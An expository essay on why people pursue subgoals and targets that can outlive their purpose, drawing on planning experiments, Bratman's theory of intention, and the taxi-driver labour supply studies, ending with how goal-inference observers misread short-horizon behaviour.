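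A simple rule, betweenness centrality, did better still. It measures how often a place lies on the shortest paths between other places. In a row of five villages, A to E, the middle village C lies between four of the six pairs of other villages, B lies between three, and A lies between none. Across the 11,117 layouts, this measure picks out much the same places as the planning-cost theory, so people may use something like it as a short cut. They are unlikely to have calculated betweenness itself, though, because that means finding the shortest path between every pair of places. Counting how often they had visited each place would be much easier, but visit counts predicted their answers less well. *Learning to Decompose* (2025) reports that human-like subgoal preferences emerge in neural networks that learn to travel through such layouts. If so, practice at finding routes may be enough to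 produce good subgoals, without any calculation of how much planning each one saves.

Participants who more often named a subgoal, instead of clicking on the goal itself, had taken shorter routes during the journeys. The correlation between naming subgoals and path length was −0.29, which accounts for about 8 per cent of the differences in path length between people. This fits the idea that subgoals help, but people who had learnt the layout well could both find shorter routes and name more subgoals. How often people named subgoals had no detectable relation to journey time.

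The answers also matched behaviour only loosely. Where several routes were equally short, 75.4 per cent of the routes people took passed through the subgoal they later named, compared with 70.5 per cent if they had picked among those routes at random. The mismatch may be partly because people answered the questions minutes after making the journeys. The screen told participants that setting subgoals might help, so the experiment is weak evidence about how often people use subgoals when nobody suggests it.

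### The nearest door

In the planning-cost theory, a person choosing a subgoal considers everything that lies beyond it. This is difficult for someone who uses subgoals to avoid thinking so far ahead. It is much easier to choose the best way to reach the subgoal, considering only the subgoal, and then plan the next stage after reaching it.

Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, defines this approach exactly. His method splits a program's task into subtasks, each with its own policy. The whole policy is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, given the policies of the smaller subtasks within it. Even then, the whole route may not be the best. Dietterich contrasts this with hierarchical optimality, which means the best total result that the same subtasks allow.

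Suppose a walker in a room with two doors wants to reach a goal outside. He divides the journey into leaving the room and then walking to the goal.

| Door | Steps to the door | Steps from door to goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Right | 5 | 4 | 9 |

The shortest way out of the room is by the left door, and the shortest route from there to the goal takes 9 steps. He carries out both subtasks perfectly and walks 12 steps in total, but leaving by another door would have taken him to the goal in 9. He walks 3 extra steps because he chose the door without considering how far it was from the goal. The better route also consists of leaving the room and then walking to the goal, so the subtasks themselves didn't cause the loss.

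The left door saves him 2 steps inside the room but adds 5 outside, so he walks 3 more steps than he needs to. If there were only one door, or if both were equally far from the goal, leaving by the nearest door would add no steps. The loss grows as the doors' distances from the goal become more unequal. If the left door were 90 steps from the goal, he would walk 93 steps by following the same rule.

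If he realised his mistake as soon as he was through the left door, he could walk the 3 steps back to where he started and then take the best route, for a total of 15 steps. A person who can turn back, and does so at once, never loses more than twice the distance to the nearest door, which is 6 steps here. If the door locks behind him, his loss has no such limit. A pupil who picks her school subjects for the highest marks this year may get them, and then find at eighteen that the medical course she wants requires chemistry. She can still go back and study it, but that will take her a year or more.

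Ines faces a smaller version of the same choice. She could pass Friday's exam by spending three evenings memorising old questions or five evenings learning how the heart works. Next year's physiology course would then take her nine evenings of catching up if she had memorised, and four if she had learned how the heart works. These are the same numbers as in the example of the two doors. If her subgoal is simply to pass, memorising is the better way to reach it, but she will spend three more evenings studying overall.

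Dietterich's method remedies this by assigning a value to each way of finishing a subtask. If leaving by the left door carries a penalty of 9 and leaving by the right door a penalty of 4, the walker compares 3 + 9 with 5 + 4 and takes the right door. The best way to complete the subtask is then also the best for the whole journey. But working out those values exactly means solving the rest of the problem. Dietterich describes a method that starts from guesses and corrects them by solving the problem repeatedly, and notes that it isn't always faster than doing without subtasks.

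People often need much less than the exact values. The walker only has to know that the right door is more than 2 steps closer to the goal than the left. Ines might only need an older student to tell her that physiology builds on the heart chapter. People who are new to a situation and have nobody to ask therefore lose the most from recursive optimality.

Dietterich accepted the weaker standard because a solution that ignores its context can be reused. In one of his examples, a program drives a taxi around a small grid to collect a passenger and deliver them. The best way to drive to a given corner is the same whether the taxi is collecting the passenger or delivering them, so the program needs to learn it only once.

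The walker benefits in the same way if he uses the room often. Suppose that on nine days out of ten he is going somewhere that is 4 steps from the left door and 9 from the right. The nearest door is then the better choice, because the whole trip takes 7 steps that way and 14 the other way. If he leaves by it every day, he walks 3 extra steps on one day in ten, an average of 0.3 steps a day. In return for that little extra walking, he doesn't have to think about doors, although his choice looks careless on the tenth day.

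A badly defined subgoal can keep an agent from ever reaching its goal, which is worse than a detour. Dietterich's version of the map has two rooms, with the goal in the right-hand one. He considers a subtask for that room that ends when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most squares a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot leaves through the door. In the left-hand room its subtask is to get out, so it goes back. It completes one subtask after another by the shortest path and never reaches the goal.

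### Plans made from short pieces

The walker and the robot are thought experiments, but *Interplay of approximate planning strategies* (Huys, Lally and colleagues, 2015) found real people losing points in much the same way. The study used a map of six locations like the one in the 2012 pruning experiment, where volunteers stopped searching when they came to a large loss. Participants started at a random location and planned three to five moves, without being told how to plan. One move earned 140 points, three lost 70 each, and the rest brought small gains or losses.

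The researchers inferred from the choices that people split these journeys into shorter pieces. Most pieces ended with the move that earned 140 points, so collecting that reward served as a subgoal. People also reused remembered pieces instead of working them out again, and different people came to favour different pieces, depending on their early experience of the task. If no useful piece began at their current location, they tended to move one location and try planning from there. Huys and colleagues calculated that these subgoals reduced the effort of planning nearly as much as the best possible subgoals would have.

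Daniel, Schuck and Niv (2015), in *How to divide and conquer the world, one step at a time*, describe a case where saving effort in this way lowered people's scores. A participant starts at location 5 and has five moves. The best sequence visits locations 1, 2, 5, 1 and 2, and collects the 140 points twice. It earns 70 points in total, so the other three moves must lose 70 points each. The sequence participants chose most often earned 60 points.

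The way they divided the journey helps explain why. The first piece of the best route was a loss of 70 points and a gain of 140, so it was worth 70. The first piece of the more popular route was worth more, and that route fell behind only afterwards. Someone who compared the routes only up to the first large reward would prefer the popular one, just as the walker prefers the left door. The popular route was the second best of all the possible routes, and choosing it lost them 10 points out of 70.

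Pruning could have produced the same choice, because the best route begins with a loss of 70. Huys and colleagues found signs of both habits across the experiment, but we cannot tell from this one case how much each contributed. Daniel and colleagues do rule out that participants were simply heading straight for the big reward, because most did not take the quickest way to it, which was the first two moves of the best route.

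Daniel and colleagues also question how far the result extends. The reward of 140 stood out from everything else on the map, so it was an obvious place to end part of the plan. It isn't clear that people would divide a task as well if nothing in it stood out. In ordinary life, exams and pay days stand out because institutions set their dates, but those dates may have little to do with where a person's own plans would best divide.

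### When the way forward leads back

Someone with no better subgoal may try to get closer to the goal with every step. This works when nothing blocks the direct route, but it fails when every solution includes a step that seems to go backwards. Psychologists have long used a river-crossing puzzle of this kind. Three hobbits and three orcs want to cross a river in a boat that holds two and needs someone to row it. On either bank, the orcs will eat any hobbits they outnumber.

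The shortest solution takes eleven crossings. After the fifth, two hobbits and two orcs are on the far bank with the boat. Until now, one traveller has been enough to row back each time. But if one orc returned alone, the hobbit on the near bank would be outnumbered, and if one hobbit returned alone, the hobbit left on the far bank would be. The only safe moves are to send back both hobbits, which undoes the previous crossing, or one hobbit and one orc, which is the correct move. It reduces the number of travellers across the river from four to two, so a solver who judges progress by that number will be reluctant to make it.

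A better subgoal removes the difficulty. If the solver aims to get all the hobbits across first, sending a pair back makes sense, because the two hobbits now on the near bank can cross together on the next trip. After that, the hobbits can never be outnumbered, and the orcs can ferry themselves over.

The Tower of Hanoi has the same feature. A player must move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg as a stopping place and never putting a disc on a smaller one. With three discs, the shortest solution takes seven moves. The first move puts the smallest disc on the target peg, where it will end up, and the third takes it off again. The third move looks like a step backwards to anyone counting discs on the target peg, but it makes sense to a player whose subgoal is to clear the way for the largest disc, which can then move to the target peg on the fourth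 move.

Solway and colleagues used a version of this puzzle in their last experiment, with 35 participants. Their theory divides the puzzle into three regions, one for each position of the largest disc. Some problems had two solutions of equal length, one that moved the largest disc once and one that moved it twice. Seventeen participants chose the solution with a single move of the largest disc more often, and seven chose the other more often. This preference added no moves, but it suggests that people first plan where the largest disc should go and keep that part of the plan short.

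Walkers in the mountains sometimes deliberately choose a subgoal to one side of their destination. *A space of goals* (2022) cites this technique, called "aiming off", which they use in poor visibility. A walker who heads straight for a bridge in fog may reach the river, see no bridge, and not know which way to turn. So he aims well upstream of the bridge and follows the river down when he reaches it. He walks further than he would on a perfect line, and for most of the way he isn't walking towards the bridge.

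## Subgoals that outlive their reason

The walker who aims upstream of a bridge picks his point because of the fog. If the fog lifts when he is halfway there, he no longer has any reason to go upstream, but he may do so anyway. Perhaps he is following the course he set earlier and hasn't thought to look up. Or perhaps he has seen the bridge but now wants to reach the point he picked. An observer would see the same detour in either case. If a companion shouted that the bridge was in view, the walker would turn if he just hadn't looked up, but might not if he wanted to reach the point itself.

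### Settling a plan and leaving it settled

In his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that people with limited time and attention do better if they settle their plans in advance and don't keep reconsidering them. He restated the argument in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) and answered an objection to it.

Bratman gives two reasons for settling plans early. First, thinking takes time, and the moment of action is often a bad time to do it. Second, people need to fit their actions together with their own other plans and with what other people are doing. In his example, he intends to fly home on Sunday evening, so he has to work out how to get to the airport. He plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, which rules out the afternoon limousine and leaves a taxi or a bus. Because his flight is settled, his wife can arrange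 to meet the plane. If he kept reconsidering whether to fly on Sunday, he would have to reopen all of these arrangements each time.

Reconsidering therefore takes time and effort, sometimes more than it is worth. In another of Bratman's examples, someone has decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert, and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than he expected. Suppose the concert would now be better by $10, but finding out whether it has seats left and how to get there would take $15 worth of his time and trouble. He does better to buy the theatre ticket without reconsidering. An observer who knew the prices and saw him pay would wrongly conclude that he preferred the play.

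He can't do this sum at the box office, though, because working out whether it is worth reconsidering takes most of the work of reconsidering. Bratman answers that people rely on habits, which make them stop and think in response to only some kinds of news. We should judge these habits by how well they serve a person's desires over the long run. If a habit is good enough by that measure, it is reasonable to act on it even when stopping to think would have led to something better.

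This seems to justify sticking to a plan even when doing so is irrational. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart had made the same complaint about moral rules. If the only reason to keep promises is that keeping them usually has good results, then someone who keeps a promise when he can see that breaking it would be better is guilty of "superstitious rule-worship". Bratman's planner could face the same charge. If her reason for not reopening plans is that this usually works out better, it's unclear why she should stick to one when she can see that it won't.

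Bratman replies that she shouldn't keep to her plan. He defends sticking to a plan only for people who haven't seen that reconsidering would be worth the trouble. Once that is obvious to her, she has to reconsider, unless she has a special reason to distrust her own judgement. A walker who hasn't looked up is therefore behaving reasonably, but once she sees the bridge, saving the effort of reconsidering no longer justifies walking on.

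The exception for distrust covers more cases than it appears to. At eleven at night, it may seem obvious to Ines, the student with the anatomy exam, that another hour of study will make no difference. She may also know that reasons to stop always seem obvious to her at that hour, when she could go to bed instead. She would then be right to keep to her plan, though a friend who had heard only her reasons for stopping would think her stubborn.

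The philosopher Edward McClennen thought Bratman did not go far enough. He used a puzzle in which a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin will make them ill for a while but do no lasting harm. The money arrives in the morning, before they have to drink, but only if a machine finds them capable of going through with it. A person who always drops a plan when it has obviously become pointless will not drink, so she will fail the machine's test. McClennen concluded that people do better if they stick to such plans, and that she should therefore drink. Bratman thinks that by the afternoon she has no reason to drink, and that a reasonable person who reflects on this will not, although it means she never gets the money.

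He allows that McClennen's answer may suit the designer of an artificial planner. The designer can install whichever habits produce the best long-run results, with or without an exception for obvious cases, because the designer won't have to follow a habit while seeing that it does no good.

### How often to look up

How often should someone check that a plan still makes sense? A simple model gives the main relationship. Let each check take c hours, and let the checks come T hours apart. The reason for whatever the person is doing lapses λ (lambda) times an hour on average. A lapse can come at any point between two checks, so it wastes half the interval on average. The time lost per hour is then

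c/T + λT/2

which is smallest when T = √(2c/λ).

If it takes six minutes to check whether a plan still serves its purpose, and plans stop doing so once in twenty hours on average, the best interval between checks is two hours. If plans stop serving their purpose once in five hours, the best interval is one hour, so a fourfold increase in the rate of change calls for checking twice as often. Someone who follows the two-hour rule will still spend about one hour in every twenty pursuing something that no longer helps, and checking more often would take more time than it saved. An observer who watched only during that hour would see effort that seemed pointless, even though the person was following the best possible rule.

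The model assumes that lapses are rare and that a check always gives the right answer. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff (1991) studied the question in a less tidy setting, a simulated grid called Tileworld. Holes appear on the grid, and a program scores points by reaching or filling them before they disappear. Their "bold" programs finished each plan before reconsidering, while their "cautious" ones reconsidered after every step. Bold programs generally did better when the grid changed slowly, because the cautious ones wasted time confirming that nothing had changed. When the grid changed fast, the cautious programs tended to do better because they soon detected that a hole had gone or that a nearer one had opened.

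*Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* (Pollack, 1994) repeated the experiment on a more complex version of the grid, where programs also had to refuel and could choose between tiles of different shapes. It tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change and ran each combination 51 times. The most committed program seldom evaluated a new option until it had finished its current plan, while the least committed always stopped to evaluate whatever had changed.

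The committed program scored higher on average at every rate of change. Its lead was small when the grid changed slowly, grew as changes became more frequent, and shrank again when they became very frequent. At the slowest and fastest settings, the lead was too small to distinguish from chance. Pollack explains the rise and fall by two effects that both grow with the rate of change. Stopping to think does more harm in a faster world because there is less time to act on the conclusion. But ignoring a new option also does more harm, because the program completes fewer of its tasks and each good one it passes up matters more.

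In Pollack's experiment caution never came out ahead, though it had in the fastest-changing of Kinny and Georgeff's worlds. This is possibly because her filtering method allows exceptions, so an option that looks important enough can interrupt even a committed program. Bratman avoids habit-worship in a similar way. Pollack also found that beyond a certain point more commitment made no difference. These results come from programs on a grid, so we can't infer from them how often people reconsider or whether they do so at the right rate. They do show that persistence can be the better policy even though it sometimes leads to the wrong action.

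### Wanting to reach the number

Ines has decided to answer forty practice questions tonight because forty seemed like enough. By the thirtieth, she is getting them all right. Her exam doesn't depend on the last ten, but many people in her position would do them anyway and then stop at forty, even if they had the energy for more.

In *Goals as reference points*, Heath, Larrick and Wu (1999) explain this with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses when choosing between gambles. People feel outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, which is often what they already have. Heath and colleagues argue that a goal can take its place. Someone who falls short of the goal then feels a loss, even if she is better off than when she started.

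Two other features of prospect theory also apply to the goal. Under loss aversion, a shortfall hurts more than a surplus of the same size pleases. Under diminishing sensitivity, each further unit matters less the further a person is from the reference point, in either direction. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman fitted a formula to people's choices between gambles. An outcome x units above the reference point has the value x^0.88, and an outcome x units below it has the value −2.25 × x^0.88. If we apply their numbers to Ines's questions, the first question is worth about 1.3 to her, the thirty-first 1.5, the fortieth 2.25 and the forty-first only 1. If the effort of each question offsets 1.2 of that value, she will do all forty and refuse to do one more. If she had set a target of thirty, she would have stopped at thirty.

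This calculation does not depend on whether answering forty questions will help her pass. She would feel just as drawn to the target if she learnt at nine o'clock that her lecturer had changed the exam format, making the old questions useless. A subgoal can therefore outlive its reason even in someone who has noticed that the reason is gone.

Much of the evidence in the 1999 paper consists of judgements about imaginary people. Jason Collins quotes one problem in *Reference dependence*, in which Sally and Trish, who both usually do 25 sit-ups, set themselves goals one day. Readers judge how such a character would feel or how hard she would try. Their answers fitted the theory, but they may not behave the way they guessed Sally would. Higgins, Kanze and colleagues (2018) add in *The Loss of Loss Aversion* that people are sometimes more sensitive to gains than to losses, and that they may use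 several reference points at once. Ines might have one target for questions and another for bedtime, and an observer who knew about only one would find her hard to predict.

### One day at a time

A target can cost money when it applies to too short a period. Narrow bracketing means making each of a series of choices on its own when the person would do better to consider them together. For example, a taxi driver might make $30 an hour on a busy day and $20 on a quiet one, and go home once he has made $240. He would work 8 hours on the busy day and 12 on the quiet day, and make $480 in 20 hours. He would make $500 if he split those 20 hours evenly, and $520 if he worked 12 on the busy day and 8 on the quiet day. He could still use a target without losing money if he set it at $520 for the two days together.

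New York taxi drivers are good subjects for studying this because most of them lease a cab for a twelve-hour shift, keep all the fares, and go home when they like. In *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers*, Camerer, Babcock and colleagues (1997) used drivers' handwritten trip sheets from 70 shifts in 1994, 1,044 in 1990 and 712 in 1988. They estimated the percentage change in hours worked for each 1 per cent rise in hourly earnings, called the elasticity of hours. A driver who always stops at a fixed income has an elasticity of −1, because earning 10 per cent more per hour gets him to that income in roughly 10 per cent less time. A driver who works longer when hourly earnings are higher has a positive elasticity. Their simplest estimates ranged from −0.19 to −0.62, and their preferred method gave figures close to −1 in the two larger samples.

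Camerer and colleagues also estimated that the few drivers they could follow over several days would have earned about 5 per cent more by spreading the same total hours evenly across their days, and about 10 per cent more by working longer on the better days. The researchers did not conclude that the drivers were simply foolish. A daily target is easy to apply, and it protects a driver against the temptation to go home early and promise himself he'll make up the money tomorrow. The target could be a satisficer's rule, a defence against weakness of will, or a number the driver has come to care about.

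### What five million shifts showed

Errors in recorded hours can distort such estimates, because researchers calculate hourly earnings by dividing a driver's income by his hours. If a driver makes $300 in 10 hours but his sheet shows 12, he appears to have worked longer and earned $25 an hour instead of $30. Enough errors like this will make it look as if drivers work longer when they earn less per hour, even if none of them has an income target.

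Camerer and colleagues saw this problem. In their preferred method, they measured how good a day was by what other drivers earned on the same date, which an error on one driver's sheet does not affect. But the sheets from 1990 cover only eight dates and those from 1988 only three. Anything else that made drivers go home early on one of those few days could have looked like the effect of a target.

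In *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* (2005), the economist Henry Farber examined what predicts whether a driver goes home after a fare or looks for another. The decision should depend on the money made so far if drivers have income targets, and on the hours worked if they stop because they are tired. Farber found that hours mattered much more. The argument continued, because a 2011 reanalysis of the same data fitted the drivers' behaviour well by allowing for two targets, one for income and one for hours, and an hours target is hard to tell apart from tiredness.

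By then New York had put electronic recorders in all its taxis. For *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, Farber (2014) had access to every trip between 2009 and 2013 and analysed a random sample of 8,802 drivers, who had worked just over five million shifts. The title refers to a popular application of the target theory, in which rain supposedly brings more customers, so drivers reach their targets early and go home when people need them most.

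The recorders showed 7 per cent fewer taxis on the street in hours when it rained. Those still working had passengers for about 5 per cent more of the time, but traffic was slower, so they covered less distance with passengers. Their hourly earnings were the same as in dry weather, so they can't have been reaching their targets sooner. Farber thinks some drivers go home because driving in the rain is unpleasant and pays nothing extra.

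His main estimate of the elasticity was 0.59, based on the earnings of other drivers on the same day to guard against errors in the records. When he compared each driver's hours with that driver's own hourly earnings, the estimate was −0.10. The main estimate was higher for night shifts (0.63) than for day shifts (0.37). That makes sense because a day driver has to hand over the cab in the afternoon, while a night driver can stay out longer on a good evening.

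A more careful version of the target theory could be consistent with some of this. If drivers base their targets on expected earnings, they will set a higher target for a busy Friday and work longer to reach it. Only unexpected changes in earnings would then produce the behaviour that Camerer and colleagues described. According to Farber, such surprises account for only about an eighth of the variation in average hourly earnings. The rest comes from the time of day, the day of the week, the season and changes in the official fare.

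The theory also predicts target-like behaviour only when the surprise is small. Farber writes the driver's satisfaction as

(1 + α)(Y − T) − cost of the hours worked, if income Y is below the target T
(1 − α)(Y − T) − cost of the hours worked, if it is at or above the target

where α (alpha) measures how much the target matters. Let α be 0.2, so that each dollar up to the target counts as $1.20 and each dollar beyond it as 80 cents. Let the driver's target be $300, and let him tire steadily, so that going on for another hour costs him the equivalent of $15 after five hours and $30 after ten. The table shows when he would stop at different hourly rates, and when a driver who tires in the same way but has no target would stop.

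| Hourly rate | Hours without a target | Hours with a $300 target | Income with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 8.3 | 10.0 | $250 |
| $28 | 9.3 | 10.7 | $300 |
| $30 | 10.0 | 10.0 | $300 |
| $33 | 11.0 | 9.1 | $300 |
| $36 | 12.0 | 9.6 | $346 |

When the driver with a $300 target earns between about $27 and $34 an hour, he goes home once he reaches it, so he works fewer hours when the rate is higher. Below that range he stops before reaching $300, and above it he keeps working after reaching it. Outside the range, his hours rise with the rate, just as they would if he had no target.

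Farber's average mixes both sorts of day, so it could hide target earning on some of them, but big surprises were rare. On 95 per cent of days, average hourly earnings were within 10 per cent of what a driver would have expected from the calendar. By Farber's formulas, a driver who minds a shortfall one and a half times as much as he enjoys a surplus, and whose elasticity would otherwise be 0.5, should stop at his target whenever the rate is between about 6 per cent below his expectation and 8 per cent above it. That range covers roughly nine days in ten. (The working paper prints a wider range of 12 to 15 per cent on either side, which the formulas give only for an elasticity of 2.) Farber then looked separately at the half of days closest to expectation, when target earning should have been strongest. The elasticity on those days was lower, at 0.38, but still well above zero.

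This is strong evidence that most New York drivers don't work to a fixed daily income, but weaker evidence about what a driver is thinking when he decides to stop. That is because Farber's method measures how drivers respond when earnings rise across the whole city, and filters out increases that only one driver gets.

Thakral and To (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, used the electronic records to study this. They compared drivers who had earned similar amounts but at different times in the shift. Drivers were more likely to stop after earning more than usual, and the effect was strong for recent earnings and faded for earnings from earlier in the day. Thakral and To explain this by a target that adjusts to earnings with a delay. A driver who does well in the morning has raised his target by the afternoon, so the extra money no longer makes him feel ahead. He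 has not yet adjusted to a lucky fare in the last hour, so it makes him feel that he has done enough.

A moving target would explain why both sides found supporting evidence. On a day that is good from the start, the target rises with earnings and the driver keeps working, as Farber found. After a late run of good fares, he goes home early, much as Camerer and colleagues had proposed. The comparison depends on separating the effect of recent income from other effects of the same fares. A long fare late in the shift brings in a lot of money, but it may also leave the driver tired or close to home.

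Researchers now disagree mainly about how quickly drivers' targets adjust and how much they matter, and less about whether drivers have them. A fixed daily target does not fit the larger data sets, and early estimates of what it costs the typical driver look too high. If the hourly rate were 5 per cent above normal one day and 5 per cent below it the next, a driver who stuck rigidly to his target on both days would earn only a quarter of one per cent less than if he had split the same hours evenly. The early estimate of a 5 per cent loss came from individual drivers' own earnings, which vary much more than this, but some of that variation is unpredictable luck. When a lucky morning is no guide to the afternoon, a driver can go home early and work those hours another day without expecting to earn less.

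Evidence from other occupations is also inconclusive. Farber cites a field experiment with bicycle messengers, who worked more overall in months when the rate per delivery was higher, but put in fewer hours on the days they worked. The experimenters took the shorter days as a sign of daily targets. But more food and drink vendors turned up to work at baseball games when they could expect to earn more.

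### Round times, easy patients and false deadlines

Marathon runners show the effect of a target more clearly than taxi drivers, because for most of them no money depends on the result. Allen, Dechow and colleagues (2017) collected 9,789,093 finishing times for *Reference-Dependent Preferences*. The times bunch just below round figures such as four hours, with a shortage just above. If runners cared only about going as fast as they could, the number of finishers should change smoothly from one minute to the next. The bunching comes partly from planning and partly from runners speeding up near the end when a round time is within reach. The researchers found that pacesetters, other runners and the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon could not explain the pattern.

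Round numbers influence people outside marathons too. According to *Round Numbers as Goals*, professional baseball players change how they play at the end of the season to finish with a batting average just above .300 instead of just below. School students are more likely to retake the SAT, the American university entrance test, if their score is just short of a round number. Retaking it may be sensible if universities also pay attention to round numbers, so the exam results are weaker evidence than the marathon times. A runner who finishes in 3:59 instead of 4:01 gains only satisfaction, and she has usually known for months that this is all she would gain.

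The desire to finish something can make hospital doctors less productive. KC, Staats and colleagues (2020), in *Task Selection and Workload*, studied six years of records from an emergency department where doctors had some freedom to choose which patient to see next. When the department got busier, they became more likely to pick easier patients. Each doctor treated more patients per shift this way, but the doctors who did this most got through less work once the researchers allowed for how complex the cases were. In the laboratory, volunteers with a heavy workload also turned to easier tasks, partly because they were tired and partly because finishing something gave them a sense of progress.

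The hospital records are observational. The mix of patients may be different in busy periods, and a doctor with a full department could have good reasons to clear the simple cases first, such as freeing beds. The laboratory work makes it more plausible that a wish to finish things also influences doctors, but it can't show how much.

Zhu, Yang and Hsee (2018), in *The Mere Urgency Effect*, tested whether a deadline can attract people even when it gives them no reason to hurry. In five experiments, participants chose between a task with a larger reward and one with a smaller reward. More of them chose the smaller reward when that task seemed about to expire, although they had ample time for either. This happened even though the researchers tried to rule out sensible reasons for doing urgent things first, such as a plan to do the important task afterwards. However, the rewards were small, so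 participants lost little by choosing the lesser one. Someone who would give up a few sweets because of a false deadline might consider the choice more carefully if a month's pay were at stake.

The runner and the participant with the false deadline both end up pursuing a subgoal that brings them nothing beyond itself. It would be odd to tell the runner she has made a mistake, but the participant probably has made one, since it is hard to see what he gained by meeting a deadline that didn't matter.

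### Would they give it up?

The easiest way to find out whether someone's persistence works against them or gives them satisfaction is to give them information. If a driver goes home once he has made $300 because he settled on that rule years ago and hasn't thought about it since, showing him what he would have made by working longer on busy days ought to change his habits. If he understands the figures and still goes home at $300, he may like the feeling of having made his day's money. He may also be tired or doubt the figures, so it helps to compare days when he drove the same number of hours but made different amounts.

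An experimenter could run another test by changing the running total on the driver's screen from the day's takings to the week's. A driver whose only trouble was narrow bracketing would start to work longer on busy days and would not want to go back. One who enjoyed reaching a daily target would probably keep track of the day's takings in his head.

It also helps to vary what the person has to give up to reach the target. Someone who gets satisfaction from reaching it will give up something but not everything, and the amount should be fairly steady from week to week. Ines might do ten unnecessary questions for the pleasure of reaching forty, but skip them if a friend rang with a spare concert ticket. Someone who persists because they haven't stopped to reconsider will carry on almost regardless of what they're giving up until they notice it, and then stop completely.

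Drivers' experience provides the same kind of evidence without an experiment. Farber reports that new drivers with low elasticities were more likely to leave the job, and that those who stayed soon learnt to work longer when the pay was better. If they had enjoyed meeting a daily target, we would expect more of them to have kept doing it. But the evidence is indirect, because some drivers may have left for reasons unrelated to targets, and those who stayed may have enjoyed meeting a target but cared more about earning more.

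None of these tests quite deals with the person who persists only to avoid feeling bad. A driver who has made $290 may know that the last $10 doesn't matter, drive for another half an hour to get it, and wish he didn't care. He knows the facts and is consistently willing to give up the same amount of time to reach the target, yet he would be better off without it. We could find this out by asking him in advance, on a morning when he has no takings to fret about, whether he wants the running total on his screen. If he asks for it to be switched off, he would rather not have the target. By contrast, a runner who buys a watch that shows how far she is from four hours has chosen to let that number push her.

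## How an observer misreads short-horizon behaviour

Questioning a taxi driver, or changing what his screen shows, can reveal a lot about why he goes home at $300. An observer that only watches has to infer his reasons from his actions, usually over just a short period. Its conclusions depend on its planner model, which is its assumption about how a person turns goals into actions. Misspecification is a mismatch between that model and how the person actually chooses.

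### One walk to the left door

Suppose an observer watches the walker in the two-door room go to the left door. The observer knows the map and knows that he wants to reach one of two places. Goal G, from the earlier example, is 12 steps away by the left door and 9 by the right. Goal H is 9 steps away by the left door and 15 by the right. The walker wants G, but he goes left because the left door is closer, at 3 steps rather than 5.

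The observer starts with equal belief in the two goals. It assumes that he compares whole routes and chooses between them by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, where each step costs 1. If he wanted G, the left route would be 3 steps longer than the right, so he would take it with probability 1/(1 + e³) = 0.047. If he wanted H, the left route would be 6 steps shorter, and he would take it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁶) = 0.998. Since the starting beliefs were equal, the observer's belief in G is now

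0.047 / (0.047 + 0.998) = 0.05

It is 95 per cent sure that he wants H, and it is wrong.

Suppose the observer knows that the person looks only at the distance to each door. He goes left with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88 whichever goal he has, so the observer's belief in G stays at 0.50. An observer that considers the two planner models equally likely averages the two sets of probabilities, and its belief in G falls between the beliefs the two models give separately.

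| Planner model | P(left) if he wants G | P(left) if he wants H | Belief in G afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares whole routes | 0.047 | 0.998 | 0.05 |
| Picks the nearest door | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Either, equally likely | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

Leaving the room is a subgoal for reaching either destination, so an observer who sees him leave learns little about which one he wants. An observer that assumes he planned the whole route misreads him because it treats his choice between doors as a choice between destinations.

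More data of the same kind makes this worse. Suppose he makes the trip on eight days and goes left on seven of them, about what we would expect from someone who usually picks the nearest door. The whole-route observer then puts the odds against G at more than four million to one. The observer that considered both planner models gives G a probability of 0.49. Someone who compared whole routes would be very unlikely to go left seven times if he wanted G, or to go right even once if he wanted H. This observer is therefore 98 per cent sure that he picks the nearest door, in which case his choice of door can't reveal his goal.

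Assuming that people are careless makes the whole-route observer less confident in its wrong conclusion, but doesn't correct it. With β = 0.1 instead of 1, its belief in G after a single trip is 0.40, which is still below 0.5, and more trips to the left would keep lowering it.

Researchers still use the whole-route assumption. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses the cost of the best plan that could follow an action to calculate how likely a person is to take that action. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) also suggests a Boltzmann rule, and describes its observer as favouring goals that would be rational to pursue. The assumption works well enough when a task is short and people can see all of it, but on the two-door map an observer using it would favour H.

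If the paths to G and H separate outside the left door, a few more steps would reveal the walker's goal. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) applies this idea to a robot that creates situations in which the person's next action will best distinguish the possible goals. But the robot needs a prepared set of policies for people with different goals, and it could still infer the wrong goal if those policies assume that people plan better than they do. The paper suggests combining the method with conversation, and leaves the problem of people changing their goals partway through to future work.

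### Records that stop too soon

The walker will reach his goal within nine steps of the door, but a student may need years to reach hers. In a 2017 essay on inverse reinforcement learning, the AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans argued that such long-term plans are hard to learn from existing records, because most of these are brief snapshots of many people, whereas one person carries out a plan over a long time.

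Snapshots of behaviour have the same limitation as opinion polls that question different people each week. If a candidate's support rises by 2 points after a speech, perhaps 2 per cent of voters switched to her, or perhaps 6 per cent switched to her and 4 per cent switched away. The polls can't show which happened. Similarly, if half the students in a hall are reading one evening and half are watching television, they may want different things, or they may all have the same plan and be at different stages of it.

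Some internet companies follow the same person for years, but they see mostly what that person does online. In Steinhardt and Evans's example, a company sees someone reading course notes and Wikipedia on most days, but is less likely to see her take the final exam or get an internship because she passed. It may see her pursue the subgoal many times without ever seeing what it was for.

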